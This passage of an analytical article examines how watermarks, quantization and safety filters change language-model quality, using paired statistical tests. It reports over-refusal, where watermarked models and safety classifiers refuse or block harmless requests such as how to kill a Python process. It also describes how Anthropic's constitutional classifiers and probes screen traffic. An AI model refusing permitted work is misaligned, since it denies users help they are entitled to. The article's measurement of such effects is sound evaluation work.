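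Rieff and colleagues provide more data on reasoning. They ran the two-contestant version of SynthID-Text on 13 models, each answering 2,000 medical questions. The watermark's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 2.1, with an average loss of 0.2. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the average runs from a loss of about 1.0 points to a gain of 0.5. This is good evidence against a large loss of accuracy on exam questions, but it doesn't rule out a loss of half a point.

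A watermark can also affect the long chain of reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. Rieff and colleagues tested this with KGW, a watermark that does not preserve the model's probabilities. At the strongest setting, marking both the reasoning and the answer made the output of four reasoning models 36% to 69% longer, and the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-27B fell from 94.6% to 77.1%. When they marked only the final answer, its accuracy was 94.1%. A distribution-preserving watermark should do much less harm, but these figures are no basis for estimating its effect. Anthropic has not specified whether it marks Claude's hidden reasoning. Rieff and colleagues did not test multi-turn conversations or tool use, which are central to agent tasks.

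### A quiz for readers

Some users expected the watermark to make Claude's prose visibly worse. Sean Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* tested this with an online quiz. The open model Qwen3-30B answered each of ten questions three times, once with the SynthID-Text watermark, and the quiz asked readers to pick the watermarked answer. Random guessing would average 3.33 out of 10.

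The first 278 participants averaged 3.92 out of 10, which seemed to show a weak ability to spot the watermark. But the watermarked answer came first in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always chose the first option scored 6. After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, 73 people averaged 3.4. The total later reached about 4,700 responses, with an average of 3.44.

With that many responses, the standard error is about 0.02, so 3.44 is significantly above chance. Goedecke suspects that some people still chose the first option every time, which would now give them 4. This would explain the whole excess if about one participant in six did it. That is plausible because 51 people in the first round scored exactly 6, the score for always choosing the first option, when guessing would produce about 16 such scores. Roughly one in eight had therefore probably clicked the first option every time.

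The quiz is decent evidence that the watermark leaves no obvious trace in ordinary prose. It does not measure accuracy, because readers were looking for odd wording and had no reason to check facts, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one. However many people took part, they all judged the same ten watermarked answers. If the watermark spoiled one answer in a thousand, there would be a 99% chance that none of the ten was affected.

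### Watermarks that changed refusals

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2026), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, looked at behaviour: whether models stayed truthful, gave dangerous help, or refused harmless requests. SynthID-Text was not one of the two schemes they tested. They mention it only as related work. Their schemes were:

- **KGW**, which uses the key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", then makes every green token more likely. In the paper's sample answers, a quarter of the vocabulary was green and the odds of a green token rose about sevenfold against the rest. A green token with a probability of 10% would rise to 45% if all its rivals were off the list.
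- **The Gumbel scheme**, which uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a random number for each token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Averaged over keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model intended, so the scheme preserves the distribution.

The main tests used four small open models, Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Verma and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many services use about 0.7, which favours likely tokens and so makes a watermark less able to affect which token is chosen. In the test with Llama, the loss became appreciable only at temperatures above 0.6.

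To test truthfulness, they asked questions that invite common misconceptions and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 5. Both watermarks lowered the scores of all four models, KGW more than Gumbel. When they repeated the test on three larger models, one scored clearly worse and two hardly changed.

They measured unsafe answers on 3,819 harmful requests, and over-refusal on 680 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers with a watermark, but only because it had become more cautious in general. Its over-refusal rose by 14.2% with KGW and by 43.5% with Gumbel. Qwen2-7B's over-refusal instead fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Over-refusal in Llama and Mistral stayed about the same.

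The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini apparently refused about 100 of the 680 harmless requests. A relative increase of 43.5% would add about 44 refusals, while an increase of 43.5 points would add nearly 300. Even 44 is about three standard errors, too many to attribute to ordinary sampling variation.

### How one key could cause the shift

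The KGW result is not surprising, because KGW changes the token probabilities. To explain the Gumbel result, Verma and colleagues suggest that the scheme restricts the randomness of token sampling and so changes the course of the text. But averaged over keys, the scheme should leave the chance of a refusal unchanged. A single key can change that chance considerably, which would matter most at the first word of the answer.

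Chat software ends each prompt with a fixed marker that opens the model's turn. If the seed depends only on the last few tokens, and these all belong to the marker, the first word of every answer has the same seed and, in the Gumbel scheme, the same random numbers. Refusals tend to begin with characteristic words, such as "I'm sorry", so one unlucky draw could make refusal more likely in thousands of answers.

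Suppose for simplicity that the first word is either a refusal or the start of a helpful answer. One key then amounts to one threshold, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. The model refuses every request for which its own probability of refusing is above the threshold, and no others. Now take a set of harmless requests in which that probability is 2% for 60% of the requests, 20% for another 30%, and 80% for the remaining 10%. Without a watermark, the model refuses 15.2% of them on average. With one key, the result depends on where the threshold falls:

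| Threshold set by the key | Share of keys | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 2% to 20% | 18% | 40% |
| 20% to 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Above 80% | 20% | 0% |

The average over all keys is still 15.2%, as the proof requires, but no single key produces that rate, and nearly one in five raises over-refusal by about 25 points. The usual standard error for 680 requests would be about 1 point, but that calculation assumes the requests are independent draws. Because they all share one draw here, an analyst using it would report a very strong effect that might reverse under another key.

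This is an inference about the study by Verma and colleagues, who do not state how many keys they used, how many preceding tokens determined the seed, or how they treated the first word. Refusals rose in one model, fell in another and did not change in two, which fits the inference. Models divide text into tokens differently and use different markers, so each would get its own random draw.

The fall in truthfulness fits less well, because if each model's result were a coin toss, all four would fall only one time in 16. Another fault could have contributed. Unlike SynthID-Text, the Gumbel scheme as Verma and colleagues describe it has no safeguard against the loops that repeated seeds can cause, and such loops would make answers worse under every key.

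Verma and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the model generates two to four answers and a separate model picks the best. The Gumbel scheme would produce the same answer each time, so they added a second random draw. The altered scheme no longer preserves the distribution, and a token with a probability of 90% drops to about 82% on average. They attribute the harm to the original scheme, so this distortion should not explain the refusals.

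SynthID-Text could have the same problem with the first word. With 30 rounds and only two plausible tokens, the seed almost completely determines the choice, so the table would look nearly the same. Whether this happens depends on how the software handles the start of an answer. Rieff and colleagues computed seeds only from the model's own output and left the first four tokens, less than 1% of the text, unmarked. The extra errors they found with one fixed key must have arisen later in the answers. Nemecek and colleagues excluded every prompt that produced a refusal, so their test could not detect a change in refusals. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude's watermark uses "a few words that come before", but not what it does when the answer has no words yet.

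### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could test the explanation by giving a model the same borderline requests with many different keys and counting refusals. An equal number of unmarked runs would show how much the refusal rate varies by chance. If the scheme preserves the distribution and a single key causes the shifts, the average over keys will match the unmarked average, but the rate will vary far more from key to key than between unmarked runs. If the two averages differ by more than chance, the fault is in the scheme or its software. Repeating the keyed runs with the first four tokens unmarked would show how much of the variation comes from the opening words.

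The precision depends mainly on the number of keys. In the example above, the refusal rate has a standard deviation of about 18 points across keys. With 100 keys, the minimum detectable effect on the average is 5 points, and reaching 1 point takes about 2,500 keys. Adding requests would hardly improve the precision. The test still needs only modest computation, because the researcher can run the model once per request, record its probabilities for the first word, and calculate how each key would change them.

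Anthropic could run a simpler check, since only the keys it uses affect its users. It could use those keys to compare refusal rates with and without the watermark, on both harmless and harmful requests. If the rates differed, it could leave the first few tokens of every answer unmarked, which would make the watermark only slightly harder to detect.

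## Quantization and losses below one percentage point

Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. Unlike SynthID-Text, it comes with no proof that the average answer stays the same, so only testing can show how much a quantized model has lost. Outsiders can test this because many open models are available in both full and reduced precision. Researchers at Amazon compared such versions and detected a loss of 0.8 percentage points, and perhaps one of 0.3. To detect a loss of 0.1 points reliably, they would have needed about 20 times as many test questions.

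### What gets rounded

Most large models compute with 16-bit numbers, usually in the BF16 format. Halving the number of bits roughly halves the memory. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports that one 9-billion-weight model takes up 18.2 GB at 16 bits, 9.7 GB at 8 bits and 5.7 GB at 4 bits.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale for each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 steps on that scale. If the steps are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2.

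A company can round three kinds of number:

- the weights;
- the activations, which the model computes afresh for every token;
- the attention cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens of a conversation so that the model need not compute them again.

### Why one model gives different answers

An unchanged model often gives different answers to the same question, even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks its most likely token. This happens because the computer rounds after each addition, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions.

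*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the result, using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The next number above 1 in that format is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

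The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and the batch, which is the set of requests that a server processes together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a different batch size can make the software split up the same sum differently. Horace He of Thinking Machines, in a post quoted by Simon Willison (2025), considers this the main reason why services give varying answers. The batch size changes from moment to moment with the number of people using the service.

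These errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three problems because the test has only 30. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME and 0.1 points on the larger set.

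When a quantized model scores half a point lower than the original, an evaluator must check whether the original would have scored that much lower on another run.

### Comparing two versions item by item

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Two versions of a model answer the same items, which the analyst then sorts into four groups. The table shows the counts for Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with and without an 8-bit attention cache.

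| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Quantized right** | d = 9,487 | c = 1,042 (gains) |
| **Quantized wrong** | b = 1,241 (losses) | a = 13,512 |

The four counts add up to N = 25,282 items. Three quantities follow from them:

- The flip probability is p = (b + c)/N. Here 2,283 items flipped, or 9.03%.
- The degradation probability is q = b/(b + c), the share of flips that are losses. Here it is 54.4%.
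- The loss of accuracy is δ = (b − c)/N = p(2q − 1). Here it is 199 items, or 0.79 percentage points.

Items that both versions get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact one-sided McNemar test computes the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses. For 1,241 or more heads in 2,283 tosses, that probability is 0.000017, so chance is a very poor explanation of the loss. The test is one-sided because it checks only for losses, which makes it more sensitive to them.

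With this many flips, a normal approximation gives nearly the same result. If there is no true difference, the variance of the measured loss is p/N, so the standard error is √(0.0903/25,282), or 0.19 points. The observed loss is 4.2 standard errors from zero.

An analyst who treated the two scores as independent would compute the variance of their difference as 2γ(1 − γ)/N, where γ is the accuracy of about 42%. The standard error would be 0.44 points, and the loss would be only 1.8 standard errors, which is below the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96 and just above the one-sided threshold of 1.645. This standard error is too large because both versions answered the same questions, while the calculation assumes that each answered its own random set and that some sets were harder than others.

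Miller (2024) of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already urged evaluators of language models to analyse paired differences. Machine-learning researchers had used one paired method, McNemar's test, by 1996, but many published comparisons of models still gave no error bars. Miller's formulas also cover scores other than right and wrong. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing reduces the variance more when the models agree more on which questions are hard.

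Miller also warns about questions that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of one Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34. The McNemar test treats every item as independent, so it can raise false alarms on a benchmark with grouped questions.

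### How many items a small loss requires

The power of the one-sided test, for a true loss δ, is approximately

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/p))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Power reaches 80% when δ√(N/p) is 1.645 + 0.842, which gives

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² · p/δ² ≈ 6.2p/δ²

The next table applies this formula to flip rates that Kübler and colleagues observed.

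| Flip rate | Items to detect a 1-point loss | 0.5-point loss | 0.1-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (8B model, simply run again) | 810 | 3,200 | 81,000 |
| 4.2% (70B model, 8-bit cache) | 2,600 | 10,300 | 258,000 |
| 9.0% (8B model, 8-bit cache) | 5,600 | 22,300 | 558,000 |
| 12.6% (8B model, 4-bit weights) | 7,800 | 31,200 | 781,000 |

For the 8-bit cache, 25,282 items give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.47 points, but only a 13% chance of detecting one of 0.1 points. Pairing reduces the number of items needed to detect a 0.1-point loss from about 3 million per version, in an unpaired one-sided test, to about half a million, but few benchmark suites contain that many questions.

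More flips make a loss of a given size harder to detect, because chance alone can then produce a larger gap between losses and gains. A surplus of losses that would stand out among 300 flips could easily arise by chance among 3,000.

### Which changes caused a loss

Kübler and colleagues used six benchmarks, ranging from 541 instruction-following items to 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Their baseline was each model at 16 bits on eight H100 GPUs. They left out the MATH benchmark for the 70B model, which reduced its total to 20,282 items. The table shows some of their results, with p-values from the McNemar test on all items together.

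| Model and change | Accuracy (points) | Flips | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1 8B** | | | |
| Same command, run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| One GPU instead of eight | +0.01 | 2.4% | 0.56 |
| Different serving software | +0.08 | 2.8% | 0.79 |
| Older GPUs (A100) | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
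| 8-bit attention cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |
| **Mistral Small 3.1 (24B)** | | | |
| 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |
| **Llama-3.3 70B** | | | |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | −0.20 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 8-bit attention cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.03 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (integers) | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| 4-bit weights | −39.46 | 53.1% | below 0.00001 |

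The first four rows show how much the answers vary without quantization. When the researchers ran the same command twice, 331 items flipped. Of these, 328 were in MATH, where the model writes out a long solution and one early difference can change the result.

FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, caused no detectable loss in the 8B model, though the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of about 0.3 points. 8-bit integers also caused no detectable loss in the 8B model, but they caused a loss of 0.61 points in the 70B model, so a good result on one model may not hold for another.

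Kübler and colleagues claim too much in presenting the 0.29-point loss on the 70B model as evidence of their approach's power. It is a single result with a p-value of 0.025, and they tested 13 altered models, so a marginal result or two could easily be luck. The loss is plausible mainly because the same change clearly harmed the 8B model.

The 70B model with 4-bit weights fell from 57% to 18% accuracy for a different reason. When the researchers spot-checked the same weights in other software, the drop was far smaller, so they concluded that vLLM, the program that served the model, probably had a bug. A 39-point drop is obvious without a statistical test, but a bug can also lower accuracy by only half a point. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend the same test for any change to serving software, including changes that in theory should make no difference.

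### One verdict from several benchmarks

A loss may be spread over all benchmarks or confined to one, and no single test is best in both cases. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks, treating them as one large benchmark. It is most powerful when an intervention does similar harm everywhere. If the harm is limited to one benchmark, flips from the others add noise that hides the loss.

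The largest-drop test computes (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and keeps the highest value. The highest of six values will often be large by chance, so the analyst simulates fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times and counts how often the highest simulated value is at least as large as the observed one. This test works best when only one benchmark is harmed.

Fisher's method takes a p-value from each benchmark and adds their logarithms. If there is no loss on any benchmark, −2 times this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. In simulations, the method's power was between that of the pooled test and that of the largest-drop test in both situations.

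The researchers count a model as degraded if any of the three p-values is below 5%. In theory, this could raise the rate of false alarms to 15%, though it was lower in their simulations. For example, the 8B model with 8-bit weights had 577 losses and 549 gains over all benchmarks, which is unremarkable. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it had 17 losses and 4 gains, and the largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014, so the model counts as degraded. The version that rounded the activations as well had 27 losses and 24 gains on GPQA. It would be odd for rounding only the weights to do more harm than rounding both, so chance is the more likely explanation. A fresh set of science questions would settle it.

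An evaluator can save money by leaving out items that never flip, since they add no information. To find them, Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3. It got 5,604 of the 12,032 questions right every time or wrong every time. Removing these questions cut the test nearly in half but kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights.

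This shortcut suits changes that act like random noise. A software fault might cause errors on questions that the original model always answered correctly, which the shortened test leaves out. Accuracy on the shortened test also no longer indicates how good the model is overall.

### Whether flips themselves are the harm

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six ways of quantizing chat models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. They argue that because a compressed model is meant to replace the original, evaluators should measure how far it departs from the original rather than its accuracy. They propose the share of flipped answers as a simple measure.

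Dutta and colleagues use the model's confidence to explain why gains nearly balance losses, even though random errors might be expected to do more harm than good. When a model is right, its first choice usually leads its second by a wide margin, so rounding errors seldom change the order. The margin tends to be small when the model is wrong. In the 70B version of Llama 2 with 4-bit rounding, 5% of the right answers on a general knowledge test changed, compared with 13% of the wrong ones.

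Suppose such a model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. About 30 of the right answers become wrong, and about 53 of the wrong answers change. If each of those 53 switched to one of the other three options at random, about 18 would become right. The real number is higher because the right option is often the model's second choice, so the gains nearly offset the losses.

To show that flips do harm, Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with free-form answers, which GPT-4 graded out of 10. The 70B model scored 7.43 at full precision, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers and found that the quantized models made more mistakes and ignored instructions more often. When asked to list only books published after 1980, for example, the 4-bit model included some from 1954.

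This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one kind of 8-bit rounding, and Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the grading. The same noise can also lower a score by 0.4 points. All six quantized versions of the 70B model scored lower than the original, but they share that one baseline, so a single run in which the original scored high by chance would put all six below it. The researchers also picked their examples by hand and acknowledge that their reading was subjective.

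Kübler and colleagues reply that small changes in accuracy are informative if one computes the uncertainty properly, and that the 2-point limit for a "negligible" change was arbitrary. They add that flips occur even without quantization, as in the first four rows of the results table. FP8 and the 8-bit cache flipped almost the same share of the 8B model's answers, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the cache caused a detectable loss. On the 70B model, 8-bit integers caused a clear loss although they flipped just 4.2% of answers, below the 5% that Dutta and colleagues call significant.

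Their most general objection is that a test needs a null hypothesis, a statement of what one would see if nothing were wrong. The null hypothesis for losses and gains is that they split evenly. They see no principled equivalent for the number of flips, because even harmless changes cause some.

Blagojevich and Sunderland show that one can measure such a baseline instead of deriving it. They tested two decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. They counted every change in the chosen option, on 2,400 questions:

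| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the same server | 0 to 0.83% | 0 to 0.92% |
| Different software, batch size or GPU routine | 0.25% to 0.42% | 0.54% to 0.67% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.88% to 2.12% | 1.04% to 1.62% |
| 4-bit quantization | 5.79% | 3.50% to 5.67% |

Every 4-bit version changed clearly more decisions than any restart or change of software did. Most 8-bit versions did too, though one kind of 8-bit rounding was hard to tell apart from the noisiest restarts. The effect of restarting depends on the set-up. The program llama.cpp gave identical results after every restart, while restarting vLLM with a 4-bit model changed up to 22 decisions. An evaluator therefore has to restart the system several times and count the changed decisions before attributing any to quantization.

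In the same study, losses and gains nearly cancelled out for one 4-bit version of the 27B model. On the full set of 31,275 questions, 436 decisions got worse and 430 got better, a net loss of six, or 0.02 points. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7B model that judges other models' answers. Rounding it to 4 bits changed 6.4% of its verdicts, while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

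Kübler and colleagues are right that flips alone do not show that a model has become worse, and Dutta and colleagues themselves describe flips as "only a warning". If 436 answers get worse and 430 get better, the average user is no worse off. But the model is no longer the same, as Dutta and colleagues point out, and a bank that has tuned its procedures to one model's decisions may have to redo that work. The losses and gains may also fall on different people, for example if answers get worse in Portuguese and better in English. A high flip rate is therefore a good reason to run the McNemar test separately for each kind of task.

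Counting changes requires no answer key. A company can run the original and quantized versions on its own users' requests and compare the tokens they would choose. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that the share of tokens that change is close to the total variation, the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the median ratio between the two was 1.05. Counting changes makes it easy to find the kinds of request that quantization affects most, though someone still has to judge whether the new answers are worse.

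### Showing that a loss is small

A developer can run a non-inferiority test to show that a compressed model's loss is acceptably small. With paired items and a margin m, the test needs N ≈ 6.2p/m² items for 80% power if the true loss is zero. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) recommends a two-sided equivalence test, which must also rule out a gain larger than the margin. Singh uses the same formula, but it gives the equivalence test only about 60% power.

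To estimate typical flip rates, Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median flip rate was 12%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Some answers had flipped in 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical. At a flip rate of 12%, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,900 items, and a margin of 0.1 points requires about 740,000.

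Most of the published comparisons were too small to support any conclusion. Among quantized versions that volunteers made of 2023 models, 5% were demonstrably within 2 points of the original, 27% differed significantly from it, and 69% were neither. Newer versions from a single company flipped only about a third as many answers, but 78% of those comparisons were also inconclusive.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so readers could not rerun the paired test. Of the 11 claims that gave enough information to judge sample size, ten used enough items to test for a margin of 2 points. A 2-point loss is 20 times the loss that would add a million failures a day in the first section's illustration.

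Creating a quantized model also involves chance. Two common 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Singh repeated both with five different samples on four models and two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. On one benchmark, changing the sample alone moved a model's accuracy by as much as 6 points. A company that quantizes a model deploys the result of only one sample, so it needs to test the exact file it will use rather than rely on published results for the method.

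### Hard problems, long contexts and other languages

Quantization appears to do more harm on harder problems. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested a 32B reasoning model with weights, activations and cache at 4 bits. The model lost nothing on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, 1.4 points on a harder set of 500 problems, and 4.2 points on 120 competition problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern across several methods. Scores fell by an average of 7% on GSM8K and 15% on competition-level problems, and smaller models lost more.

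The direction is plausible, because a long solution gives rounding errors more chances to change a token. The size of the loss is much less certain. A loss of 4.2 points on a set of 120 is only five problems. If 15% of the answers flipped, the standard error would be 3.5 points, so this result alone could be due to chance.

Evaluators often run reasoning models several times on each problem to make up for short tests. In a typical case, Miller's formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points when 198 questions are asked once each, and 7.5 points when they are asked ten times each. Further repeats help little because they don't reduce the error that comes from having so few questions. Kübler and colleagues warn against counting repeats as separate items, since enough repeats would make any difference look significant. They instead average each problem's scores, swap the two versions'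 averages at random, problem by problem, and count how often the shuffled data show a loss as large as the real one.

They used this method on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with 24 runs per problem. An 8-bit cache lowered the score by 0.16 points, but rerunning the original raised it by 0.47, so the test could not have detected a small loss. It did detect a loss of 7 points when they limited the model to 32,000 tokens of context instead of 128,000. Limiting context to save memory can therefore harm a reasoning model far more than rounding does, because it cuts off long solutions.

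Long conversations need separate tests because the attention cache grows with every token, and late in a conversation the model relies on a large store of rounded numbers. None of the six benchmarks in Kübler and colleagues' main experiment was designed to test this, so the 0.79-point loss from the 8-bit cache may be a poor estimate of the loss after 100,000 tokens.

Evidence on languages other than English is also thin. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested models on 67 tasks in Polish that required software tools. Going from 8 to 4 bits, a 7B model lost 4 tasks and gained 8, which is consistent with no change. With only 12 changed results, a loss would have been statistically significant only if the model had lost at least 10 tasks and gained at most 2, a net fall of about 12 percentage points. An 11B model lost 19 tasks and gained 1, which is far beyond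 chance. But its 3-bit version did better than its 4-bit version, so the problem may be in that particular 4-bit file rather than the number of bits. Because the comparison includes no English tasks, it can't show whether quantization harms performance more in Polish than in English. That would require giving the 8-bit and 4-bit versions the same tasks in both languages and comparing the losses.

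## Safety filters and refusals of harmless requests

Unlike quantization, which can slightly change any answer, a safety filter leaves almost every answer unchanged and withholds a few completely. The loss in quality therefore comes mainly from harmless requests that the filter blocks. Anthropic tested a filter on 5,000 real conversations and described a 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals as not statistically significant, but a paired analysis suggests that the rise was real. It also affected users unevenly, because a filter for weapons hardly affects a novelist but may block a chemist several times a day.

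### How a filter works

Most filters are classifiers, models trained to score how likely a text is to be harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds and uses them:

1. The company writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
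2. A language model writes many requests and answers of each kind, and the company trains the classifiers on them.
3. An input classifier reads each request.
4. An output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it. After every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

Some services send a flagged request to another model, usually a less capable one, instead of blocking it, so the user may get a worse answer.

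Lowering a safety filter's threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic prioritized security in its prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. An improved version refused about 1.74%.

Average quality is a poor measure of how often a filter blocks harmless requests. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, everyone who rates a blocked request gives a thumbs-down, and 70% of ratings were positive before. The thumbs-up share falls by 0.07 percentage points, but a live test with 100,000 ratings per arm can reliably detect only drops of about 0.6 points or more. An evaluator should instead measure the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks.

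Even when a filter has a low false-positive rate, nearly all the requests it blocks can be harmless. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter blocks 50 in 100,000, at least 49 of the 50 blocked requests are harmless.

### Was the 0.38-point rise real?

Sharma and colleagues drew their 5,000 conversations at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The filter they tested covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, the better-known figure, and the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. The 1.74% above came from a filter that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

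Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds that the rise was not statistically significant. Neither the post nor the main text of the paper gives a confidence interval, but we can calculate one. A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals.

A filter can only add refusals. If the researchers applied it to one fixed set of answers, all 19 changes were therefore from an answer to a refusal. In the McNemar test from the previous section, that is like tossing 19 heads in a row, which has a probability of about one in 500,000. The 95% interval for the rise is 0.23 to 0.59 points.

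The researchers may instead have generated new answers for each version, in which case some refusals would have appeared or disappeared by chance. Even then, a net rise of 19 refusals would be statistically significant unless more than 90 conversations in total had switched between refusal and answer.

The result looks much weaker if one treats the two refusal rates as coming from separate samples, as Anthropic did when computing its error bars. If Claude refused 2% of conversations without the filter and 2.38% with it, the interval for the rise would run from −0.19 to +0.95 percentage points, which includes both zero and a rise of almost a full point.

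Although the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, the best estimate is 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations, nearly four times the 0.1-point loss in the first section's illustration. Some of these refusals may have been correct, because real traffic contains some dangerous requests. Anthropic later treated the rise as real when its post about the successor, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, listed it as a drawback of the first system.

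### The successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the new filter in a "shadow deployment", in which a filter runs on live traffic and records what it would have blocked. The test covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The new filter has two stages. A probe, a very simple classifier that reads numbers the model has already computed, checks everything and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The paper compares four designs:

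| Design | Queries refused | Added computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier first, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design, with the probe first | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic reports that the final design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model and that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the old figure counted conversations and the new one counts queries, and a filter has several chances to intervene in a long conversation. If conversations averaged five queries and the filter stopped one query in each affected conversation, 0.38% of conversations would be about 0.08% of queries. In the paper's table, which counts queries throughout, refusals fell by only about a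 third from the older design to the final one, and two designs that Anthropic did not choose refused fewer queries.

The paper gives no sample size or confidence interval for the 0.05% figure. The interval would be 0.037% to 0.066% with 100,000 queries, and 0.049% to 0.051% with 10 million, which is more plausible for a month of traffic. Sampling error is therefore probably a minor problem. The 0.05% covers all refused queries, and the paper does not report how many were harmless, which is a bigger problem.

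### A rise that the average hides

A hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, 10,000 of them from microbiologists, and refuses 1% of requests in every field. If a new filter raises the refusal rate for microbiologists to 11% and affects nobody else, the overall rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%, because the other 990,000 requests dilute the increase.

Suppose the company looks for the change in a live test, with 5,000 requests in each arm:

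| How the company draws each 5,000 | Requests from microbiologists | Refusals, old and new | Rise with 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 50 and 55, all fields | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| 500 from each of ten fields | 500 | 5 and 55, microbiology only | 10 ± 2.9 |

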